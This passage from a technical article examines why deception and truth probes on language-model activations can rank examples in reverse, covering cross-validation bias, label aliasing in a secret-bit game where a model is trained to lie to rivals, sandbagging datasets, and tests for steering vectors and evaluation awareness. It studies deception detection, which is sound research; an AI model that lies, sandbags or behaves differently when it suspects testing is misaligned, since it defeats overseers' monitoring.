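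Parker and colleagues found that a nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an example's distances to the two class means, didn't show the bias when they tested it on 50 examples in ten dimensions. In an activation space it can fail badly. Suppose five positive and five negative activations are all independent noise with unit variance in each of 4,000 coordinates. The squared distance from a new vector to the mean of k others averages 4,000 × (1 + 1/k). For a held-out positive, that is 5,000 to the mean of the other four positives and 4,800 to the mean of the five negatives. It looks like a negative only because an average of five is less noisy than an average of four. The difference between the two squared distances has a standard deviation of only about 90, so nearly every held-out example is closer to the wrong mean and the pooled AUROC is close to 0. With 100 coordinates, the AUROC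 would still be only about 0.3. The bare projection θ·x doesn't have this systematic shift, because it doesn't use distances to the means.

### Cross-validation without the bias

Pooled scoring can be repaired in several ways, and all of them work by making the compared scores comparable:

- **Score within folds.** Compute an AUROC in each fold and average them. Any shift that affects a whole fold then cancels. Parker and colleagues recommend this, and in their no-signal simulations it stayed at 0.5. It can't be used with leave-one-out, since a fold with one example contains no pairs.
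- **Leave-pair-out.** With five examples of each class there are 25 pairs, and each fit uses four positives and four negatives.
- **Rebalanced folds.** Whenever a positive is held out, drop a random negative from the training data, and vice versa, so that the class counts never change. Austin and colleagues call this rebalanced leave-one-out, and it gave an average AUROC of about 0.5 on random data. Parker and colleagues proposed the same idea for larger folds.

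Austin and colleagues repeated four published analyses and found that rebalancing raised the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021, so the bias is small when there is a clear signal and a moderate penalty. They advise against rescaling each fold's scores by the probe's scores on its training data. This rescaling worked for logistic regression, but it produced AUROCs above 0.8 on random data for a nearest-neighbour method when the classes were very unequal.

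None of these repairs removes the lopsided distribution that comes from drawing training and test examples from one small pool. Dealing with it still requires either a test that refits the probe or examples from outside the pool.

Matching the average reply length of positives and negatives across the whole pool can make a probe rank in reverse, because any length imbalance in the held-out set then creates the opposite imbalance in the training set. It is better to balance length within each set, as Feng and colleagues did with the order of their answer options.

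### Swapped labels and signs

Coding mistakes can also reverse a probe's ranking, and they are probably easier to make than cross-validation bias. One file may use 1 for deceptive while another uses 1 for honest. The Python library scikit-learn sorts class names alphabetically and gives positive scores to the second one, so with the labels "deceptive" and "honest", a high score means honest. Subtracting the class means in the wrong order gives −θ instead of θ, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

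Scoring the training examples reveals many of these mistakes. With thousands of coordinates, a probe can completely separate the training classes even if the data are noise, so the training AUROC should be close to 1. If it is close to 0, the code has reversed the sign somewhere between fitting and scoring. If it is close to 1 and the held-out AUROC is low, the two sets may use different label codes, or all the training labels may be swapped. Reading two or three examples of each class in both sets will show whether either has happened.

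Random labelling errors can't reverse a ranking unless most labels are wrong. If a share e of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the scores, the expected AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

where A is the AUROC with correct labels. With A = 0.84 and a fifth of the labels wrong, this is 0.70. An AUROC of 0.16 requires every label to be swapped, or errors that depend on what the probe measures.

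### A truth probe that measures the prescribed answer

A probe can also rank in reverse when the code is correct and the test set is large. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, each trial assigns two random letters to the two possible answers, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter the model is about to produce.

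Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. He then fitted logistic probes to predict the true bit from the activation just before the answer. The final-layer probe fitted only on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials over three training runs. A final-layer probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

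The AUROC of 1.000 shows that the true bit was still linearly readable, so the 0.006 does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth. The ally trials can't determine what the first probe measures, because on every ally trial the true bit is also the answer that the rules of the game prescribe. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe therefore have identical training labels, and fitting them gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

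On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Changing every label from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 turns each correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, while ties still count one half. So for any probe fitted on ally trials,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

The probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The labels alone guarantee that the two values sum to 1, so measuring the second gives no further information about the model. Jayabahu used the sum to check the code, and across 751 combinations of layer and experimental setting it differed from 1 only by rounding error.

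A simplified model with two coordinates shows when such a probe reverses. Let t be +1 or −1 for the true bit and a be +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer, and suppose the activation is (t, ra), where r is the relative strength of the prescribed answer. On ally trials a = t, so the class means are (1, r) and (−1, −r), and θ = (2, 2r). On rival trials a = −t, and the score is

2t − 2r²t = 2t(1 − r²)

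The probe still ranks rival trials correctly if r is below 1, but ranks all of them in reverse if r is above 1. Fitting on equal numbers of ally and rival trials makes the second coordinate average to zero, so θ = (2, 0) and the ranking is correct for any r.

Jayabahu's results fit this model, although he doesn't propose it himself. They show that perfect aliasing allows a reversal but doesn't always lead to one. In every reversed case whose layer-by-layer results he plots, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layer and reversed only closer to the output. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

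### Frozen and refitted probes

A related problem appears when researchers compare several prompts or checkpoints and fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu ran Llama 3.1 8B on the game under 15 system prompts, without any reinforcement learning, so the model's weights were the same throughout. He fitted a probe on ally trials under one prompt and applied it unchanged to the other 14. He also fitted a separate ally-trial probe for each of the 14.

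| | Lowest AUROC on rival trials | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| New probe for each prompt | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| One frozen probe | 0.875 | 1.000 |

Some prompts appear to reverse the model's representation of the truth when measured with refitted probes, but not when measured with the frozen probe. For the prompt with the largest difference, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation couldn't have distinguished them. The model's behaviour didn't predict the refitted result either. Under two prompts, the model lied to rivals in 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

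It makes sense to report both frozen and refitted probes, because a frozen probe shows whether one particular direction still works, while a refitted probe shows whether the information is still there. Jayabahu also made a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes fitted on both contexts of the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

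### Limits of the secret-bit experiment

The probe fitted on both contexts had about 700 training trials instead of about 350, including rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The approach also requires labelled deceptive examples, which a developer won't have if their model has never been caught lying.

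The more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could be detecting a copy of the input that survives to the last layer rather than what the model believes. In the version where the model must infer the bit, the probe fitted on both contexts stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it can't simply have copied a word from the prompt. But reinforcement learning failed to produce a reliable deceiver in that version, so Jayabahu had to use a model instructed to lie, which lied on only some of the rival trials.

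He also doesn't claim that perfect aliasing explains other published failures, such as the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on one deception dataset. He didn't keep the exact class counts for the main results, so he can't give confidence intervals. But with roughly 150 rival trials in each test, chance could not plausibly produce an AUROC of 0.006.

### Reversals between deception datasets

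Less artificial datasets show reversals too. A 2026 experiment reused the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging dialogues of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability.) Llama 3.3 70B had written the replies, and five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters now read them. Probes tested on held-out dialogues from their own training dataset had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91, but over 30 tests on a different dataset the average was 0.468. The results were most extreme for probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging:

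| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

With 420 deceptive and 512 honest dialogues, a useless direction's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.019, so even 0.273 is about 12 standard deviations below 0.5. The reversals are real on this dataset, but all five models read the same texts, so they are not five independent confirmations. If deceptive sandbagging replies share wording or formatting with honest role-playing replies, every model will encounter it. The role-playing dialogues are free text, though, while the sandbagging ones are multiple choice. Even the 1-billion-parameter model separated honest from deceptive sandbagging dialogues almost perfectly when trained on them, which suggests an easy surface cue.

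Flipping the sign would raise these AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to flip it requires labelled sandbagging examples, and it would be better to train on those.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that such reversals can depend on the model's size. It trained probes on factual questions that the model answered under instructions to be honest or to lie. On a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts its own estimated belief, the probes had AUROCs of 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Flipping the sign based on the two smallest models would have given an AUROC of 0.247 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The paper also tested whether the probes came from the wrong layer for the new data. Moving to the best layer for the target dataset slightly lowered the average AUROC in both models it examined, so the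 choice of layer didn't explain the reversals.

Another result from the same paper suggests that ambiguous labels may be a cause. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly anyway. In the two models checked, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 both on these examples and on the real lies. The probes may therefore have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, and their ranking could easily reverse on a dataset where instructions and lies are related differently.

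### Truth that violates an expectation

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, changed the relation between truth and honesty by asking Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies. Probes trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

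An AUROC below 0.5 is unsurprising here, because the labels in this training set are the opposite of factual truth. A probe that learned only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0 on ordinary statements, and one that learned only whether a statement violates expectations could have any AUROC. The observed 0.28 is compatible with a mixture of the two.

Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that worked well on every one of them. As in Jayabahu's game, a direction with the right ranking existed, but examples of a single kind hadn't been enough to find it. Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing it with a probe trained on the target dataset. For directions u and v and test data with covariance matrix Σ, they computed

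uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which doesn't account for how much the activations vary along each direction. A probe that ranks in reverse therefore tends to give scores that correlate negatively with those of a working probe.

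### Truth probes and negation

A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", might learn whether the two places belong together rather than whether the statement is true. These labels agree on affirmative statements but are opposite on negated ones. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France belong together. By the same identity as in the secret-bit game, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for belonging together add up to 1 on negated statements.

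Researchers disagree about who is to blame when truth probes fail on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failure to the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

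| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama 2 13B Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe differed very little. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough and that weaker models don't represent truth consistently across negation. Their probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes can't have created the truth direction.

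The table is good evidence that the model matters. It doesn't show that weaker models lack a direction that works for both kinds of statement, because every probe was trained only on affirmative statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024), discussed by Jayabahu, found that training only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements separates them. In the two-coordinate model above, a larger language model could succeed simply because its general truth feature is relatively stronger.

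Training on both affirmative and negated statements would largely settle the dispute. If the resulting probe ranks new statements of both kinds correctly in Llama 2 7B, the problem was the affirmative-only training set. If it fails, the model probably has no linear truth direction that survives negation at that layer. Results near the success threshold also call for some caution, because an AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success and 0.49 as a failure.

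### Anti-learnable datasets

Adam Kowalczyk has argued that some datasets are anti-learnable, meaning that standard methods fit the training examples well but systematically rank the held-out ones in reverse. The smallest example has four points, with positives at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negatives at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When (1, 1) is held out, the remaining positive is (−1, −1) and the negatives average (0, 0). The difference of means is therefore θ = (−1, −1), and the held-out positive scores −2. By symmetry, the other positive also scores −2 when held out, and each negative scores +2. Leave-one-out and leave-pair-out both give an AUROC of 0.

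The idea appealed to brain-imaging researchers who kept getting accuracies below chance. In a mailing-list message, *revisiting the issue of below-chance classification performance*, one of them noted that shuffling the labels brought performance back to chance. The researcher reasoned that the classifier must be extracting meaningful information but had somehow learned exactly the opposite labelling.

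Others read such results as a sign of low power. According to *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, below-chance results tend to occur when effects are small, and researchers should interpret them as poor performance. In *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability*, a forecasting study from South Africa, models sometimes did worse than chance on test data but well on training data, so a forecaster could not have known beforehand to flip the predictions. The study therefore treats below-chance accuracy as an absence of skill.

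For the four points, the low-power reading is correct for new data. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so D is zero and the earlier formula predicts the reversal. That reversal depends on drawing the test point from the same small pool as the training points. On new points drawn at random from the four positions, any fixed direction has a true AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each class is symmetric around zero. A nonlinear probe could learn the dataset's real structure, but a linear direction fitted on it won't rank new examples in reverse.

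But low power can't explain every AUROC below 0.5. The 0.157 on 932 sandbagging dialogues and the 0.28 reported by Ying and colleagues both came from probes trained on a separate dataset. In such cases the direction contains information about the test labels, and more examples from the same source as the test set should show the same reversal.

### Checks that separate the causes

The causes lead to different results in three tests, shown in the columns below. In the first, the researcher freezes the direction and scores new examples of the same kind as the training data. In the second, the researcher repeats the whole procedure many times, shuffling the labels and refitting the direction each time. In the third, the researcher uses the frozen direction to score new examples of the kind that showed the reversal.

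| Cause | New examples of the training kind | Average with shuffled labels | Fresh draw of the test kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversed in the code | below 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Pooled scores from unequal folds | 0.5 or above | below 0.5 | 0.5 or above |
| Nearly equal class means in a small pool | about 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Ambiguous training labels or a change of dataset | above 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |

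Two of these causes can't explain the ranking P P P N P N N P N N if the researcher followed the plan for the ten examples, which doesn't use cross-validation. The remaining possible causes are a coding mistake, ambiguous training labels, a difference between the datasets, or chance.

It makes sense to start with the quickest check, scoring the training examples and reading a few from each class. A positive control is also quick. For an experiment comparing two sounds, *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* suggests first testing whether the data can distinguish sound from silence. The equivalent for a probe is to test an obvious property, such as the language of the reply. If the same code can't detect that, there is little point in interpreting a reversed ranking for deception.

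A researcher can look for ambiguous labels by listing other properties that matched the label in every training example, such as whether the prompt told the model to lie, whether the answer was the expected one, or whether the statement contained a "not". The researcher can then collect examples in which the label and the suspected property disagree, refit the probe on a mixture of these and examples in which they agree, and test it on new examples of each kind. If the refitted probe ranks both kinds correctly, the information was available, but the original training set did not determine which direction the probe would learn. If real incidents are scarce, the researcher can construct the extra training examples.

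## Testing a steering direction on held-out prompts

AUROC measures how well a direction separates the existing activations of two classes. Steering shifts the activations by a positive or negative multiple of the vector to change what the model does, so it needs its own held-out test. The best design compares the model's output on each prompt with and without steering. With this design, ten prompts can be enough to detect a vector that works on nearly all prompts, but they are too few to estimate precisely how many prompts it harms.

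### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

Adding αθ to an activation x changes its score from θ·x to θ·x + α‖θ‖². If α is positive, the score goes up regardless of what the model outputs, so a higher score is not evidence that steering worked.

Steering can even move the behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered single attention heads, the components of a layer that pass information between tokens. Across three models and five concepts, they found vectors with a high AUROC that made the model show less of the concept when added and more when subtracted. These inverted vectors also lowered the projections in later heads that detect the concept, while normal ones raised them. They used this difference to decide which vectors' signs to flip, and the flips improved an established steering method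 in 27 of 30 experiments.

A researcher therefore can't tell from the AUROC of 0.16 in the ten-example ranking which way adding the vector would push the model, and has to run the model with the vector added to find out.

### The paired design

1. Fix the layer, the vector, its sign, the strength and the outcome measure.
2. Run each held-out prompt without the vector and record the outcome.
3. Run the same prompt with the vector, and subtract the first outcome from the second. This gives one difference d per prompt.
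4. Repeat step 3 with random vectors of the same length.

For multiple-choice prompts, the outcome measured is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. For free text, the outcome is usually a rating from a judge model.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that increasing the steering strength first strengthened the target trait and then weakened it, while coherence fell throughout. Trying several strengths on the ten test prompts and reporting the best one inflates the result, just as choosing the best layer does, so the strength should be chosen using other prompts. The plan also needs a rule for incoherent replies. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, counted an answer as misaligned only if the judge rated its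 coherence at least 50 out of 100.

A steering test needs random vectors for comparison because adding any large vector disturbs the model, and the disturbance may favour one answer on every prompt. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The vector shifted the logit difference by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions shifted it as much, but 5% shifted it by more than about 2.35, over half as much.

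Beating random directions is fairly weak evidence for a steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the vector, so the comparison only shows that it does more than unrelated directions. Luo and colleagues also rebuilt the vector 320 times after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within training pairs. Four of the rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original missed the planned 1% threshold. But all four had a cosine above 0.80 with the original, so they pointed in a similar direction.

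Vectors of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the vectors' strengths so that all of them changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Using equal lengths is simpler, but each vector's effect on those probabilities is still worth checking.

The researcher can rank the real vector's absolute mean shift among those of the random vectors. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random vectors. Nadaf used a single random draw for each control and notes that the intervals therefore cover variation between prompts but not between draws. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the effect of each random vector item by item, and its main pattern was stable over five draws.

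A claim that the vector works requires two tests. The first ranks the vector among random ones to test whether its effect is unusual on these ten prompts, and the second tests the ten differences against zero to check whether the effect extends to new prompts.

### The exact sign test

The sign test uses only the direction of each shift. If a vector is equally likely to move a prompt either way, and the prompts are independent, the ten signs behave like ten coin tosses with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. One outcome has all ten prompts moving in the intended direction, 10 have nine, 45 have eight and 120 have seven. Adding up the outcomes at least as extreme and doubling gives:

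| Prompts moved in the intended direction | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 |
| 9 of 10 | 22/1,024 = 0.021 |
| 8 of 10 | 112/1,024 = 0.109 |
| 7 of 10 | 352/1,024 = 0.344 |

If one more prompt moves the wrong way, the p-value rises from 0.021 to 0.109 and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. No p-value between these two is possible, so a test at that level has a false-positive rate of only 2.1%.

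The test excludes prompts whose outcome doesn't change. This can remove many prompts when the outcome is yes or no, because any prompt the model answers honestly both with and without the vector is excluded. At least six of the ten prompts have to change for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

### The sign-flip permutation test

The sign test ignores the size of the shifts. Suppose the vector changes the logit difference on ten prompts by

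+2.2, +1.8, +1.5, +1.2, +1.0, +0.8, +0.6, +0.4, −0.3, −0.2

The mean shift is 0.9. Eight of the ten shifts are positive, so the two-sided sign test gives p = 0.109. The test ignores the size of the shifts, so it doesn't take into account that the two negative ones are among the smallest.

The sign-flip test keeps the sizes of the ten shifts and tries every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of the 1,024 combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here the mean is 0.9 or more only when the sizes of the shifts with a minus sign add up to 0.5 or less. This happens in five combinations, which have minus signs on none of the shifts, on 0.2 alone, on 0.3 alone, on 0.4 alone, or on both 0.2 and 0.3. Reversing every sign in these five gives another five with a mean of -0.9 or less, so p = 10/1,024 = 0.010.

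The sign test can also give the smaller p-value. If the shift with the largest magnitude were −2.2 and the other nine were positive, the sign test would give p = 0.021. The sign-flip test would give p = 0.150, because 154 of the 1,024 sign combinations would have a mean at least as extreme.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, enumerates every combination for up to 20 tasks. It then repeats each test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks. On the two sets of shifts above, the signed-rank test gives p-values of 0.010 and 0.084. Because three tests are available, the plan has to name the one that will decide the result.

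*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) states that the sign-flip test is exact for any number of pairs if reversing the sign of any difference leaves the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. A mean effect of zero doesn't guarantee this symmetry. Suppose a vector improves nine prompts in ten by 1 point and worsens the tenth by 9 points. Its mean effect is zero, but 35% of random sets of ten prompts contain none of the harmed prompts, and each of those sets gives p = 0.002. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements, describes the test as conservative with very few pairs, which is true when the symmetry holds. If a vector may have large effects on a few prompts, any test on only ten prompts can give false confidence.

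### Unpaired tests and repeated replies

An exact Mann-Whitney test that treats ten steered outcomes as one class and ten unsteered outcomes as the other discards most of the information, because it ignores which outcomes come from the same prompt. Suppose the unsteered logit differences are −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9, and steering raises each by exactly 1. All ten prompts move in the intended direction, so the sign test gives p = 0.002. But a steered outcome exceeds an unsteered one in only 55 of the 100 possible pairings, and the Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.74. The differences between prompts hide the effect of steering unless each prompt's own baseline is subtracted. The Mann-Whitney test also assumes 20 independent outcomes, but two runs of the same prompt are not independent.

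If the model samples its replies at random, one reply per condition is a noisy measurement. For each prompt, the researcher can sample, say, 20 replies with the vector and 20 without, average the ratings in each set, and subtract. Ten prompts still give ten differences, because the prompt is the independent unit. Averaging also reduces ties between the two conditions when each reply is rated yes or no.

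Failing to group test items by prompt can change the conclusion. One of Nadaf's experiments restricted which weights could change during fine-tuning and measured the effect on misalignment. Treating every test item as independent gave an effect of −0.541, with a one-sided sign-flip p-value of 0.033. Grouping the items by prompt gave a larger estimated effect, −0.647, but raised the p-value to 0.052.

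### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual prompts, using two models and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each prompt at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference. They introduced the term "anti-steerable" for prompts with a negative slope, where the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable. In some, the prompts formed two clusters, one of which responded in the wrong direction.

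The answer format was part of the explanation. In some datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was option A, and in others when it was option B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the training data. A vector that only promotes the letter A will help every prompt whose desired answer is A and harm the rest, so it gets a perfect result if the desired answer is A in all ten test prompts. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the mean standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer encoding and 0.00 with the reversed one. It is therefore a good idea to run each prompt with the options in both orders and average the two shifts.

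In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B, using 250 training and 500 test examples for each. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Vectors from all seven kinds had a positive effect on average, yet 29 to 43% of the samples shifted in the opposite direction. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50%. These counts ignore the size of each shift, so they don't measure how much harm steering does.

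### Reversed on average or mixed

If a steering vector moves only three of ten held-out prompts in the intended direction, it may be reversed on average, like those of Torop and colleagues, in which case subtracting it will help. Or it may help some prompts and harm others, in which case flipping its sign only changes which prompts it harms. Both can be true of the same vector, because Torop and colleagues define an inverted vector by its average effect over prompts, and such a vector can still help a minority of them.

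Ten signs rarely separate these explanations. The table gives the chance of each outcome of the sign test at the 5% level:

| Share of all prompts that the vector helps | Significant in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 26% | below 0.1% |
| 67% | 10% | 90% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 33% | below 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | below 0.1% | 26% | 74% |

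Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors help roughly two-thirds of prompts on average. A vector that does this well will pass the test only one time in ten. To have 80% power to distinguish it from a vector that helps exactly half of prompts, the test needs about 70 prompts.

Exact confidence intervals for the share of prompts that move the right way lead to the same conclusion. With three of ten prompts moving the right way, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%, so the vector could move nearly every prompt the wrong way or most of them the right way. Even with ten of ten, the interval runs from 69% to 100%, so the vector could still move about three prompts in ten the wrong way.

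The mean difference can also have the opposite sign from most of the individual differences. If eight prompts improve by 0.5 and two worsen by 3, the mean is −0.2. A paper should therefore report all ten differences, which fit on one line.

Sampling more replies to the same prompts can show that a vector has mixed effects. If the researcher samples 50 replies per condition and finds that replies to one prompt reliably improve while replies to another reliably worsen, no more prompts are needed to establish this. It remains uncertain how common each kind of prompt is.

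### Does class separation predict steering?

If a direction separates the classes well, one might expect it to steer well too. Braun and colleagues found that it does. They projected activations onto the steering vector and computed

d′ = |difference of the class means| / √(average of the two class variances)

Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer prompts moving the wrong way. If both classes have normal scores with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to one of 0.92. d′ keeps growing as the classes move apart, but AUROC can't exceed 1. The classes were already fully separated in the most steerable datasets, so AUROC could hardly have ranked those datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same relation, but for the same model and 36 datasets, so it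 isn't independent confirmation.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the result to six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two classes. They measured steerability as Tan and colleagues did, but on the average over prompts. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

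Bas and Novak found no such relation. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from speaking like a pirate to deception, the correlation between separation and steering performance was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, a 95% interval for that correlation is roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so a small sample can't explain the gap from 0.76. The studies measured different things:

| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
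|---|---|---|
| Separation | difference relative to the spread within classes | raw difference |
| Outcome | change in logit difference per unit of strength | average trait rating after steering |
| Format | multiple choice | free text |

Two class means can be far apart while the classes still overlap heavily, if the activations vary even more, so the raw difference between the means doesn't measure how well the classes separate. Noise makes the raw difference longer when there are fewer examples, which may be why Bas and Novak saw it shrink as they added training data, even though steering improved. They also describe the measure inconsistently, in one passage as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait expression between the positive and negative data.

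A trait rating after steering reflects both the vector's effect and how much of the trait the model shows without steering, so the rating can be high even if the vector does nothing. Subtracting the unsteered rating for each prompt would fix this.

Some of the correlation behind the positive result may come from vector length. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't rescale their vectors to equal length, so when the class means are further apart, each unit of steering strength shifts the activations further. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because on the persona datasets the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its parts did, with one model as an exception. Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't test the fluency of free text.

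Separation relative to spread is a reasonable way to choose which vectors to test, at least for multiple-choice behaviour. Nobody has shown that it predicts steering in free text well enough to replace the test, and an AUROC from ten examples is a very rough estimate of separation.

### Evaluation awareness

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used one direction for ranking, prediction and steering. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented one task, which was said to come from a real user in one prompt and from an evaluator in the other. At the best layer, the direction distinguished prompts from an honesty benchmark from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models.

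The next test was whether the direction predicts which prompts make a model mention that it is being tested. A judge rated three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts from 0 to 3. The absolute rank correlation between the prompt's score and the judge's rating stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was below the highest for random directions.

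The direction's poor predictions for individual prompts are weaker evidence against it than they seem. All 1,000 prompts came from the benchmark, so this test measured how well the direction distinguished evaluation prompts from one another, whereas the AUROC measured how well it separated them from ordinary requests. At least 93.9% of each model's replies also had a rating of 0, which left little variation to predict. Still, anyone who had seen only the AUROC would probably have expected better predictions.

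Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards the evaluation side in four models. In three of them, the average rating rose by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points at the best combination of layer and steering strength. The fourth responded irregularly and returned many empty replies. A direction can therefore change a model's average behaviour without predicting which prompts will elicit that behaviour when the model isn't steered.

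The averages also don't show how many prompts the steering affected. Heidari and colleagues interpret an average rating above 1 to mean that, in expectation, the response to any prompt makes some mention of testing. But an average of 1.5 could equally come from half the prompts having a rating of 3 and half a rating of 0. The paired difference for each prompt would distinguish these cases.
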